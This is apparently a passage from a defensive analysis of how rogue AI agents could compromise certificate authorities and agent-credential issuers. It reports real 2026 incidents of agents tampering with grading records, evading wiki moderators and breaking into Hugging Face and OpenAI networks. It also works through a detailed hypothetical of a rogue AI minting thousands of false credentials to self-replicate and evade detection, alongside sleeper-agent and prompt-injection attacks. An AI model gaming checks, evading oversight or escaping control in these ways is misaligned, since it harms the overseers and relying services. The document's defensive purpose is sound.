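The agents sometimes tampered with their records to convince the grading software that they had solved a task honestly, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

Fortune (2026) reports a case that is closer to concealment. OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on a German wiki, and when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. Outside researchers took this as a sign that employees had shut the agents down. Evading a wiki's moderators still falls far short of deceiving a security team during an investigation.

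To keep control of a public issuer, an AI would have to falsify the issuer's logs, satisfy its auditors and keep its access when keys are routinely replaced. It would also have to use its power sparingly, because each false statement it issued would give someone else evidence of the compromise. Storm-0558 chose few targets, probably for this reason, and the State Department still caught it after about a month.

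The 2026 incidents are also better evidence of what AI agents can do than of what they aim to do. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get test answers and did not appear to be targeting Hugging Face for its own sake. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the safeguards and instructions in its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems during this test by more than 99%. But an issuer also has to expect attackers who run models without such safeguards, and the developers themselves turn them off for some tests.

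### The inside route

An AI system would not need to break into an issuer that had already given it access. No issuer is publicly known to have lost control this way, so the evidence comes from other companies and from laboratory work.

An AI assistant at a hypothetical CA writes part of the software that checks who controls a domain. It leaves out one character in one of several methods. The code would look the same whether it did this by mistake or on purpose. From then on, certain false applications pass the check, and the CA signs certificates for them with its genuine key. Its records show only normal approvals. People made this kind of error at DigiCert, where a missing underscore went unnoticed for about five years.

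The computers that test and package new software are another way into an issuer, because they usually hold passwords and keys. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported that researchers had found a weakness in a version of Anthropic's coding agent for GitHub that could expose such secrets when the agent processed text from outsiders. Agents can also leak secrets with no attacker involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's system variables, where programs often keep credentials, and leaked live passwords.

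Somebody might also tamper with the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent" with a hidden payload. Advanced AI agents were able to detect the edits. Attestation would also help, but only if the change came after the issuer approved the model, because the altered files would then no longer match the approved hash.

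An AI that approves applications faces a different danger, because a dishonest applicant could hide instructions for it in text it has to read, such as a company description. Issuers, including DigiNotar, have traditionally required two people to approve a request in case one is deceived or corrupt. Two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for two people, since text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other.

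The OpenAI incident was partly an inside case, because the agents were working in the company's own research network. In July they replaced a trusted software image in the Artifactory server's storage with one of their own. Any system that requested the trusted image could have run the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. On 19 July they also obtained tokens for the services that managed OpenAI's cloud identities, stored secrets and automated software builds. At an issuer, an intruder could use such services to change what gets signed.

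*What the OpenAI security incident teaches us about workload identity* (Davison, 2026) quotes Nicolas Blank, a technology executive, who argues that identity and access controls determined how far the agents could go. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, the narrowest possible permissions and no production credentials during tests. For an issuer, this would mean that an AI may propose code but may not install it on the signing servers or request a signature. The advice is sound, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents gained most of their powers through flaws and not because anyone had assigned them. An issuer would need a barrier that still holds after the agent's own computer has been compromised.

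### Forgery without a break-in

An attacker who broke the mathematics behind a digital signature could forge an issuer's signature without touching its systems, so even the best guards and logs on those systems would not help.

#### The MD5 forgeries

A CA signs the hash of a certificate, so its signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. Cryptographers had known since 2004 how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but some CAs kept using MD5.

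In December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues presented *MD5 considered harmful today*, which showed how to forge a CA certificate by exploiting MD5's weakness. They prepared an ordinary website certificate and a second one that would make its holder a CA. Using a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3s, they calculated filler data that gave both the same MD5 hash. Then they bought the ordinary certificate from RapidSSL, a CA whose serial numbers and issue times they could predict, and copied its signature onto the second. Browsers would have accepted any certificate signed by the new CA. The researchers gave the forged CA certificate an expiry date in the past to prevent misuse.

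RapidSSL's records would have shown only a normal sale. The company quickly stopped using MD5, but it could not search its files for earlier forgeries by someone else.

Attackers used a similar method to spread Flame, a spying program that security companies discovered in 2012 on computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers forged a certificate by exploiting a Microsoft licensing service that still relied on MD5, then used the certificate to disguise the program as a genuine Windows update. Microsoft withdrew trust in the certificates involved. Stevens later concluded in *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013) that the makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so somebody had kept a working forgery method secret while public discussion concerned a different one.

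#### What AI found in 2026

AI systems now contribute to this kind of research, and three sets of results from late 2026 need separating.

In September, two engineers using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring the kind of number used in RSA, a common signature method. Anyone who factors an RSA key's public number can work out the private key. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) puts the new record at 896 bits, up from 829, and reports one engineer's warning that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. That threatens old devices and other systems that still use keys of this length, but not current website certificates, for which industry rules require at least 2048 bits. By the usual estimates, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 2^80 steps and a 2048-bit key about 2^112, roughly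 four billion times as many.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a special structure. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that an attack using this algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to the new methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The attack does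 not affect the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most issuers use today, because they do not rely on lattices.

The remaining results are the most relevant to issuers, but outsiders know the least about them. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguishes Anthropic's papers from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to the newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Until someone publishes the details, outsiders cannot judge whether the discoveries would let anyone forge a CA's signature or only affect other uses, such as keeping messages secret. Flame is a reason to take unpublished attacks seriously, but a prompt switch would have stopped it, because it relied on an obsolete method that Microsoft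 had left in service.

A practical attack on a signature method would be worse than the loss of any one issuer, because every issuer that used the method would fail at once and customers could not protect themselves by switching issuers. The public certificate logs might not help, because they also sign their timestamps, and an attacker who broke their signature method could forge those too.

### Tempting targets that are hard to hold

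One reason to expect attacks on issuers is that they are few and valuable. An agent that steals one company's password has to start again at the next, whereas a false signature from a CA works almost everywhere. Agents can also examine many issuers at the same time, and attackers need only the weakest, so the weakest issuers on the trust lists deserve more attention than the average one. In the earlier example of 100 issuers that may all sign for any name, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 9.5% if each has a 0.1% chance. If attackers that cost little and run continuously raised each issuer's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 39%. These figures are illustrative.

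Automation adds to the danger. A CA that signs certificates automatically has to keep its working keys active, as DigiNotar did, and an attack can be over before staff return to work. The agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend. DigiNotar's intruder took 23 days to get from the first web server to the first rogue certificate, although the two targets were too different for a fair comparison of speed.

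However, issuers are usually easier to defend than Hugging Face. The agents got into its production systems with a malicious dataset, and a data-sharing platform has to process complicated files from strangers. A CA mostly receives short requests in a fixed format and can refuse everything else. It can also keep its signing servers on a separate network with few connections. Outside auditors inspect it regularly, although auditors passed DigiNotar and missed eMudhra's weak keys.

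A CA can also keep its root key offline in a vault and use it only a few times a year, to sign certificates for the intermediate CAs that issue certificates day to day. Even an AI that controlled every computer in the building could not use that key unless several people opened the vault and activated it. It might try to deceive them, for instance by altering the request they are about to sign, but no agent is known to have done this.

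Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to find the intrusion among its daily alarms and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. An issuer would benefit from having such a model ready in advance, if only because it should not send stolen keys to an outside service.

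These defences vary by type of issuer. An identity provider has to keep its signing keys online, and a cloud company's own agents may work close to them. An agent registry may hold no signing keys for its agents, so an intruder only has to change a list. The newest parts of the system therefore lack the protection that an offline root gives CAs.

The agents that entered Hugging Face could probably already have signed false credentials for a short time at a badly run issuer. They found previously unknown flaws, while DigiNotar's intruder got in through outdated software and a weak password. Gaining lasting control of a well-run CA would be far harder. Even if an AI had controlled the CA's signing servers for a month, up-to-date browsers would stop trusting the certificates those servers signed once staff noticed, took the root key out of the vault and revoked the intermediate CAs.

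## How a gated agent web would fail, step by step

When a certificate authority (CA) loses control of its signing servers, browser makers can stop trusting its certificates, and they have spent fifteen years learning how to do so. Services that admit AI agents have no comparable group to cut off a compromised issuer. No takeover of an agent issuer has become public, so studying one requires working through a hypothetical case and comparing its steps with real incidents.

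The numbers in this hypothetical case are all invented. One large issuer signs credentials for agents that shop, book travel and rent computing power. The credentials last 24 hours, and agents renew them automatically. Honest agents use them for 4 million sessions a day. Most services refuse agents without an accepted credential, and many accept only this issuer's. The case assumes that a rogue AI then gains control of the software that approves new operators, though this would be hard at a well-run issuer.

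Research on rogue replication suggests why an AI might want such control. Reid and colleagues use the term for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that the copies keep running after the original task has ended. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this from people deliberately releasing self-copying agents, and notes that an AI acting on its own initiative faces extra barriers. It warns that there is "no single off switch" once the copies have spread. The copies need servers, and usually money to pay for them. On a gated web they would need accepted credentials to buy anything, and a compromised issuer could supply as many as they needed.

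### Admission and spread

On day 1, the rogue AI registers 400 invented companies, and the issuer signs credentials for 25 agents at each. One of these 10,000 agents asks a cloud company for a server. As its rules require, the cloud company checks the signature, the expiry time and its trust list. It finds nothing wrong and rents out the server, because the false registrations are in the issuer's records, which it can't see.

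The rogue AI could have run all its copies under one credential, a weakness Otsuka and colleagues describe, but a service would probably notice one agent renting servers in forty countries on the same afternoon. Ten thousand agents that each send a little traffic look like ordinary customers.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reputation system in which an agent's invented identities praise each other until a stranger mistakes them for satisfied customers. Agent identities are already easy to create in bulk where nobody limits them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each.

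By the second week of the hypothetical case, the 10,000 agents are opening a million sessions a day. They also collect new credentials from the services they use. The cloud company gives its new customer an account and access keys, and a shop saves a login for later visits. These keep working after the issuer's original credential expires. The SolarWinds intruders similarly kept their access by attaching extra credentials to their victims' cloud applications.

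One false credential may also help an agent obtain others. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of agents, would let credentials form chains across issuers, so that one organisation certifies what an agent can do and another endorses it. If the first issuer were compromised, the second could endorse a false statement even though its own systems were secure. Agents can also pass their authority to sub-agents, which can pass it on again, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that one compromised identity may therefore lead to failures among all of them.

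### Detection

Each service sees only a small part of the problem. A shop notices a few agents that dispute their payments, and a cloud company notices customers whose cards stop working. Both report the agents to the issuer as dishonest customers. The rogue AI promptly revokes the reported credentials and registers replacements. Because complaints seem to work, nobody suspects the issuer.

Services would see the pattern if they compared records, since all the bad agents belong to operators that registered within the same few days. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes reporting systems that would let people and agents share such incidents. But someone also has to look at the whole population of agents, and Reid and colleagues point out that nobody on the open internet can do this by default. A company that filters traffic for millions of websites comes closest. The real attacks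 on login providers suggest that a customer with unusually good records might notice first. In the hypothetical case, a payment company spots the pattern on day 19, and the issuer's staff lock the AI out a day later.

### The exposure window

The time for which relying parties accept false credentials depends on three quantities:

*W* = *D* + min(*R*, *L*)

*W* is the exposure window, which starts with the first false credential. *D* is the time it takes to detect and expel the intruder. *R* is the time a revocation then takes to reach relying parties, and *L* is the remaining life of the last false credential. Only the smaller of *R* and *L* counts, because a credential stops working as soon as the revocation arrives or the credential expires.

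| Hypothetical issuer | *D* | *R* | *L* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour credentials | 20 days | 3 days | 1 day | 21 days |
| One-hour credentials | 20 days | 3 days | 1 hour | 20 days and 1 hour |
| 200-day credentials | 20 days | 3 days | 200 days | 23 days |
| 200-day credentials, incomplete records | 20 days | 60 days | 200 days | 80 days |
| 24-hour credentials, fast detection | 2 days | 3 days | 1 day | 3 days |

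Cutting a credential's lifetime from a day to an hour shortens the window by only 23 hours, while detecting the intruder 18 days earlier shortens it by 18 days. Short lifetimes don't help during *D*, before the intruder is detected, because an issuer under the rogue AI's control keeps renewing credentials when agents ask. They matter most when revocation is slow or the issuer doesn't know which credentials to revoke.

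In the DigiNotar breach, *W* was 50 days. The first rogue certificate dates from 10 July 2011, and the company revoked the Google certificate on 29 August, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder's last traces in the outer part of the network date from 24 July, which puts *D* at about 14 days. The remaining 36 days were *R*, which was so long because DigiNotar's staff didn't know the certificate existed.

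If certificates had lasted only one day in 2011, the formula would give a window of about 15 days, ending on 25 July. The mass interception in Iran began on 4 August, so one-day certificates might have prevented most of the documented harm, although they would not have helped while the intruder was inside. The intruder would presumably have tried to stay longer or started the interception sooner, however, so the comparison shows only how much depended on *R* in this case.

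If an intruder copies the signing key, *D* ends only when relying parties stop accepting that key. Short credential lifetimes then make no difference, because the intruder can choose any expiry date.

*R* is also hard to measure. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the gateways that connect agents to tools, describes how a task that a gateway approved earlier may still be running after the gateway receives the revocation notice. Reid and colleagues write that an issuer has no reliable way to announce a revocation without a central service in contact with every relying party. Existing decentralised systems instead rely on short-lived credentials, which are poorly suited to agents that run for months.

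### The distrust calculation

By day 20 the intruder is out, but it has altered the issuer's records, left hidden accounts and may have copied a key. Nobody can tell which of the 5 million daily sessions belong to rogue agents. Relying parties can remove the issuer from their trust lists, but that blocks 4 million legitimate sessions a day along with the 1 million rogue ones.

If a blocked honest session does harm *h* and a rogue session does harm *r*, distrust reduces total harm when 1 million × *r* is greater than 4 million × *h*, which means a rogue session must do more than four times the harm of a blocked honest one.

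The answer differs by service. A weather site loses almost nothing when a rogue agent reads its forecast, so it has little reason to turn away four honest agents for each rogue one. A cloud company that may be renting servers to a self-copying AI could estimate *r* at thousands of times *h*. A single decision for the whole web would be wrong for many services. They could instead keep accepting the issuer for reading public pages and reject it for payments and new accounts.

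The ratio also depends on time. If honest operators can move to another issuer within three days, distrust blocks 12 million honest sessions in total. If the rogue sessions would otherwise have continued for 30 days, distrust stops 30 million of them and is worthwhile when *r* exceeds 0.4*h*. If there is no other issuer to move to, the ratio stays at four for as long as the block lasts, a problem browser makers know from the largest CAs.

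### Who could decide

Each service can decide for itself, but most small ones would leave the decision to whoever checks signatures for them, which would be a few companies that filter traffic, process payments or run registries. Those companies could act within minutes on their own systems, but it is less certain that they would dare to. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system, and no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a procedure. The fear of lawsuits is realistic, because one of DigiCert's customers obtained a court order against a revocation in 2024. If a traffic company also sold credentials that compete with the issuer's, people would suspect its motives even if its decision was right.

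*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour role play about a related problem, held at the research organisation RAND. Analysts and current and former US officials played members of the National Security Council during a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure. The attack later turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. In every run, participants questioned whether the government could order a wide shutdown of the affected systems, and noted that it would need help from the companies that build and run them.

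The participants also wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response. Measures against an attack by China would have ruled out the cooperation with China that they thought a rogue AI would require. The decision to distrust an issuer is simpler, because false signatures are equally dangerous whether a government, a criminal or an AI ordered them. The exercises are weak evidence of how a real decision would go, because they didn't involve credentials and they record what some experienced people thought they would need.

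### How responders would recognise each other

On day 20, every large service receives a message that announces the issuer's new key and asks the service to accept it immediately. The message has a valid signature made with the issuer's old key, but the services can't tell from the signature whether the issuer's staff or the rogue AI sent it.

The responders also depend on the compromised issuer. Their agents use its credentials to collect logs from other companies, and some employees log in to the shared incident channel through it. If services stop trusting the issuer, the responders lose access to the logs, but while services still trust it, the rogue AI can join the channel under a colleague's name and read the plans.

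Participants in one RAND run expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and asked for a trusted means of communication that did not depend on the usual networks. A modest version would be enough for an issuer to start with. The security staff of the issuer, the main traffic companies and the payment networks could meet in advance, exchange keys that no outside issuer has signed, and keep each other's phone numbers on paper. They could confirm a new issuer key by calling one of those numbers and reading out the key's fingerprint. Because an AI can imitate a voice, they would also need a code word that nobody has ever typed into a computer. Investigators' tools also need emergency access that works without the issuer.

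This works for a few dozen people who have met. Thousands of smaller services would have to rely on public announcements, which are more credible if several independent organisations publish the same key fingerprint. These arrangements have to be in place before the crisis, since people would otherwise have to establish trust through the systems they suspect.

### Recovery

Distrusting the issuer stops the rogue agents from opening new sessions with the old credentials. But copies of the AI still run on rented servers and hold the accounts and access keys they collected before then. Each service has to find and close every account that an agent opened with a false credential, and it can't rely on the issuer's records to identify them.

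*Identity Management for Agentic AI* distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. An identity that remains registered after revocation is a dormant threat, because its trust relationships may survive. But deleting everything would destroy evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that an organisation can withdraw an agent's rights and keep its records. After a takeover, the issuer could suspend every agent and restore the honest ones one group at a time.

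Deciding which operators are honest is slow. The browser makers' cut-off by date of issue doesn't work with 24-hour credentials, because every credential in use on day 20 was issued after the break-in. The cut-off has to be based on when the operator registered. Operators who registered before day 1 could return first if somebody outside the issuer has a copy of the registration dates. Without one, everyone has to apply again. If the issuer has 50,000 operators and its staff can properly check 500 a day, honest operators could wait up to 100 days.

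*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions. A travel company can cancel a booking, and a bank can sometimes recover a payment. But nobody can retrieve data that an agent has copied to a server in another country, or undo the copying of the AI itself.

### A poisoned registry

In a variant of the hypothetical case, the issuer is not compromised, but the rogue AI controls a large agent registry and adds 10,000 entries for its own agents. The draft standard by Guerreiro and colleagues lets an entry contain an agent's whole card instead of a link to it, so the AI can write its agents' names, purposes and contact details into the registry. It needs only one server to host their public keys.

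The AI can also remove honest agents from the list. Services that receive a removal notice are supposed to check it against the full list, but that doesn't help when an intruder controls both. A registry that requires users to log in could show the false entries to shops and a clean list to investigators.

AI authorship alone would not make the new entries look suspicious to people reviewing the list. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on a related kind of listing, servers that offer tools to agents, where the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with agents in a shared environment, agents have also registered themselves on public registries.

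Recovery is easier than after the loss of an issuer, because the honest agents still hold their keys and anyone who kept yesterday's list can find the additions by comparing it with today's. *R* is then the time until services fetch the corrected list. *Beyond DNS* advises saving such information for less time than the shortest-lived credential lasts, and checking high-risk agents, such as those in finance or healthcare, against several sources. Services would probably skip these extra checks for agents that only read public pages.

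### A compromised attestation service

In another variant, the rogue AI controls an attestation service. The service now approves the AI's copies, whatever they run on, and can also reject legitimate machines. If the issuer uses the same service before it signs a credential, a bank that demands both a credential and an attestation doesn't have two independent defences, because both depend on one false approval.

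A compromised attestation service is easier to investigate than a compromised issuer. If someone has stored the chips' original signed reports, another attestation service can recheck them and list the wrong approvals. An approval with no matching report is also suspicious. After a false registration, investigators must instead find out whether each company exists. Honest agents also recover faster after an attestation failure, because they can send a fresh report from the same hardware to another service. However, the original reports may be unavailable, because relying parties often receive only the verdict and the compromised service may have deleted the rest.

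### Faked signs of compromise

An attacker may do more damage by convincing people that a sound issuer has failed. Such attacks have precedents, although none involved an AI.

On 5 September 2011, the hacker who called himself Comodohacker claimed responsibility for the DigiNotar breach and said he had broken into several other CAs, including GlobalSign. Dark Reading's *GlobalSign* (2011) reproduces the company's account of what followed. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates the next day and stayed closed for nine days. It hired Fox-IT to investigate and rebuilt its issuing systems on the assumption that someone had breached them. In fact, someone had breached only a web server that had no connection to those systems, and the investigators found no rogue certificates. The halt also affected customers of other companies, such as Cloudflare (2011), which apologised to new users for delayed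 registrations.

GlobalSign's caution was reasonable, because Comodohacker had shown a real link to the DigiNotar breach. A rogue AI could copy the method by breaking into an unimportant server, leaving traces there and announcing a larger breach. This kind of attack would do more damage to a sound issuer if its credentials were short-lived. In 2011, certificates that GlobalSign had already issued kept working during the halt. If an issuer of 24-hour agent credentials stopped signing for nine days, all its honest agents would lose access within the first day.

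Attackers can also target individual credentials. In 2017 the security researcher Hanno Böck ordered test certificates from Symantec and Comodo, then falsely reported that their private keys had leaked and supplied forged keys as evidence. SecurityWeek reported that Symantec revoked its certificate, while Comodo was not deceived. Symantec could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the certificate's public key verified signatures made with the supplied key.

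Genuine evidence can have the same effect if whoever supplies it wants the revocation. DigiCert (2018) describes how Trustico, a reseller, asked it to revoke a large number of certificates and at first gave no proof of a compromise. Trustico's chief executive then emailed DigiCert about 20,000 of the customers' private keys, which meant that industry rules required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. An attacker who has stolen many agents' keys could likewise shut those agents out by publishing the keys, because the rules would require the issuer to revoke the agents' credentials.

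Responders who may be looking at faked evidence need to adjust the distrust calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the issuer really is compromised. If it is, distrust stops 1 million rogue sessions a day and blocks 4 million honest ones. If it isn't, all 5 million sessions are honest, and distrust blocks every one. On average, distrust pays only if

*r* / *h* > (5 − *q*) / *q*

When responders are certain that the issuer is compromised (*q* = 100%), the ratio is four, as before. It rises to nine when *q* is 50% and to 49 when *q* is 10%. An intruder who controls the issuer wants responders to believe that *q* is low, while an attacker faking a compromise wants them to believe that it is high.

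A partial measure does less harm if the alarm is false. The issuer, or the services that rely on it, could refuse newly registered operators for a few days and keep accepting renewals from existing ones. Honest agents that are already registered would be unaffected. If the compromise is real, the rogue AI keeps the agents it has but can't add more, unless it can also falsify registration dates.

False alarms also do lasting harm, because people learn to ignore them. ENISA cites the New Zealand bank BankDirect, which accidentally let a certificate expire. Of the 300 users who saw the resulting security warning, all but one dismissed it. The people who decide whether to distrust an issuer might also start ignoring warnings after enough false alarms, even though software would keep processing them.

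### Whether a gate can be worse than none

A service that keeps all its other defences is no less safe with a failed gate than with no gate. The danger is that services stop checking what agents do because the issuer has vouched for the agents.

Suppose rogue agents make 100 attempts a day to defraud a shop. Without a gate, the shop's own checks stop 90, and 10 succeed. The shop then adopts a gate that keeps out 95 of the 100, and it relaxes its own checks so that they stop only half of what gets through. On a normal day, an average of 2.5 attempts now succeed. While the issuer is compromised, all 100 pass the gate and 50 succeed, five times as many as before the shop adopted the gate.

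Over a year, the gate leaves the shop better off as long as the issuer is compromised for fewer than about 58 days. A 50-day compromise, like DigiNotar's, would make the gate barely worth having. But attackers would try more often once they had found a way in. If they make ten times as many attempts while the issuer is compromised, the limit falls to between five and six days, and a 50-day compromise leaves the shop with about seven times the fraud it would have suffered without a gate. If the shop had kept its own checks at full strength, the same number of attempts would have done no more damage with a failed gate than with no gate.

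No published study appears to have measured whether services drop other checks when they adopt agent credentials, so the evidence is indirect. Cloudflare plans to let merchants exempt every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard from its other bot filters, which suggests that services are tempted to drop other checks. Audits had a similar effect before 2011. ENISA noted that DigiNotar's website displayed a report confirming that it complied with European standards, and Dutch public bodies relied on such reports instead of assessing the risk themselves.

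AI agents may also be too trusting of other agents. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which adding one persuasive but dishonest agent to a debate among several agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Those debates didn't involve credentials. A valid credential would probably make a dishonest agent more convincing, but that is a guess.

Services that bear their own fraud losses, however, have good reason to keep their checks. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to use trusted infrastructure where they can and still treat every unknown agent as untrusted. Whether companies will follow that advice probably depends on the burden, since a second check slows down honest customers every day and may be needed only once in ten years.

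#### Spending limits

Hard limits on spending and on the number of actions work even when nobody knows that the issuer has failed. Limits on each agent aren't enough, though, because whoever controls the issuer can create any number of identities. If a shop lets each agent spend €50 a day, 10,000 rogue agents can spend €500,000. A joint limit of, say, €20,000 a day for all operators that registered in the past month would hold however many identities the AI invents. Honest newcomers would have to share that limit, which may be too strict for a fast-growing market. The bank or the shop also has to enforce the limit itself, because whoever controls the issuer can raise a limit that is stated in the credential.

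#### Monitoring what agents do

Services can also watch for unusual behaviour, such as agents from unrelated companies using the same payment details or becoming active in the same minute. This could shorten *D*, which is the largest part of the exposure window in most of the hypothetical cases. It works less well against new agents, which have no past behaviour to compare with, and against an AI that can imitate ordinary customers for weeks. It is also difficult to set thresholds that catch rogue agents without blocking honest ones.

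#### Slowing less capable systems

The best argument for a gate is that most rogue AIs could not take over an issuer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, including buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests simplified real conditions, and the institute thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, though models have improved considerably since.

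A gate that stops weaker systems gives everyone else time to prepare. The institute makes a similar argument about safeguards against AI misuse. They can't work forever, but they create an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widespread. A gated web might offer the same kind of delay, although the institute did not test one.

Its results also suggest that a gate would do the most good if it kept checking agents after they rented a server. The models of 2025 were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A cloud company that checks an agent only when the agent first rents a server tests a skill the models already had. If the company also required a fresh credential and reviewed the customer's behaviour every few days, it would be harder for a copy to stay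 on the server. A rogue AI that controlled the issuer could still renew the credential, but it would have to pass the behaviour check each time.

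## Designs meant to survive the loss of an issuer

Spending limits and behaviour checks reduce what an agent can do with a false credential. Other proposals change the credential system so that an attacker who takes over an issuer gains less or loses control sooner. Several of them protect well against a stolen key, but it is much harder to protect against an issuer whose own management or AI deliberately issues false credentials.

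### Confining each issuer to its own agents

The simplest rule is that an issuer may vouch only for its own organisation's agents. An airline's issuer can sign for agents under airline.example, but a shop's software rejects anything that issuer signs in a bank's name. A company that runs its own agents can work under this rule, but a commercial certificate authority (CA) couldn't, because its business is certifying other organisations' names. Web Bot Auth already comes close, since keys published at one address are valid only for that address.

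How much this helps depends on how many agents share the name. A break-in at a small airline exposes a few dozen agents, but a large AI developer may run agents for millions of people under one name.

Confinement also fails if everyone accepts some other issuer as well. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) gives the example of a company whose payment and order systems accept tokens from a login service in another part of the company. An attacker who controls the login service reaches both parts, despite any boundary between them.

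Taipale and Lainio, who work at a Finnish financial group, also calculated how much such boundaries reduce expected damage. They took a map of 32 connected services from a demonstration ticketing system and divided it into as many as six trust domains, each with its own root. This cut the expected damage by up to 36% within their limit on added delay. But they set the chance of losing a root to zero, so the figure covers only break-ins at individual services that can pass credentials on to others. They note that if every root were equally likely to fail, that risk would add the same amount of expected damage to every layout.

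### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested confinement together with several other checks. They simulated eight organisations modelled on universities. Each had its own CA and five agents, which handled admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. The CAs had no common root, and the organisations only exchanged public keys.

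Ordinary software outside the AI models made the checks, in this order:

1. **Identity:** the agent has signed the request with its own key.
2. **Certificate:** a member's CA issued the agent's certificate, for its own organisation. The certificate has not expired, and nobody has revoked the agent or its organisation.
3. **Attestation:** the agent's model, tools and standing instructions match the approved versions.
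4. **Policy:** each time an agent uses a database, the software applies fixed rules. For example, a request from another organisation may read records but not change them.

The system also kept a signed log of permitted actions, but the log did not block anything. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 attacks against two of the organisations. They tested each attack with five AI models and five wordings, and ran each combination three times, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five AI models voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

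| Checks switched on | All 14 attacks stopped | Compromised partner | CA vouching for another organisation | Swapped AI model | Hidden instructions in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 37% | 75% | 0% | 51% |
| Identity | 49% | 37% | 75% | 0% | 53% |
| + certificate | 61% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| + attestation | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| + policy | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

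Many attacks failed even with no checks because the models refused to carry them out. This protection varied widely between models. Two never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time.

In the compromised-partner attack, a partner organisation sent another organisation training material containing a hidden instruction. Once the recipient had revoked the partner, the recipient's software refused to deal with it, and the share of attacks that were stopped rose from 37% to 93%. The remaining 7% was five trials, and in four of them no judge returned a verdict, which Nguyen and Husain counted as a failure.

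This result shows that revocation works after somebody has discovered the compromise and told the recipient. It does not measure how long discovery or notification takes, and these delays made up nearly all of the exposure window in the hypothetical cases above.

In every trial, the software stopped a CA that vouched for another organisation. This is unsurprising because the check only compares two names, so the result doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the attacker's request.

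The checks did little against attacks that used valid permissions. Even with everything switched on, only about a third of the attempts to combine private data from two offices failed, because an honest task can look the same. The log flagged these cases for later review. Honest tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond per request.

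The overall rise from 43% to 84% is partly inferred, because for three attacks, including the one with the dishonest CA, Nguyen and Husain measured only the stage without checks and the stage that stopped the attack. For the other 11 attacks, the rise was from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models under test. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were small and old by late 2026, so newer ones might refuse more or fewer of the attacks.

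The simulation also left out much of what goes wrong at real issuers. All eight organisations ran in a single process on one computer, so signatures never crossed a network. Nguyen and Husain did not include key replacement or a way to distribute revocations, and did not measure how long recovery from a stolen key would take. The signature did not cover the certificate's expiry date, so someone able to alter the certificate could extend its validity. The attestation check relied on accurate reports from the agent's own computer.

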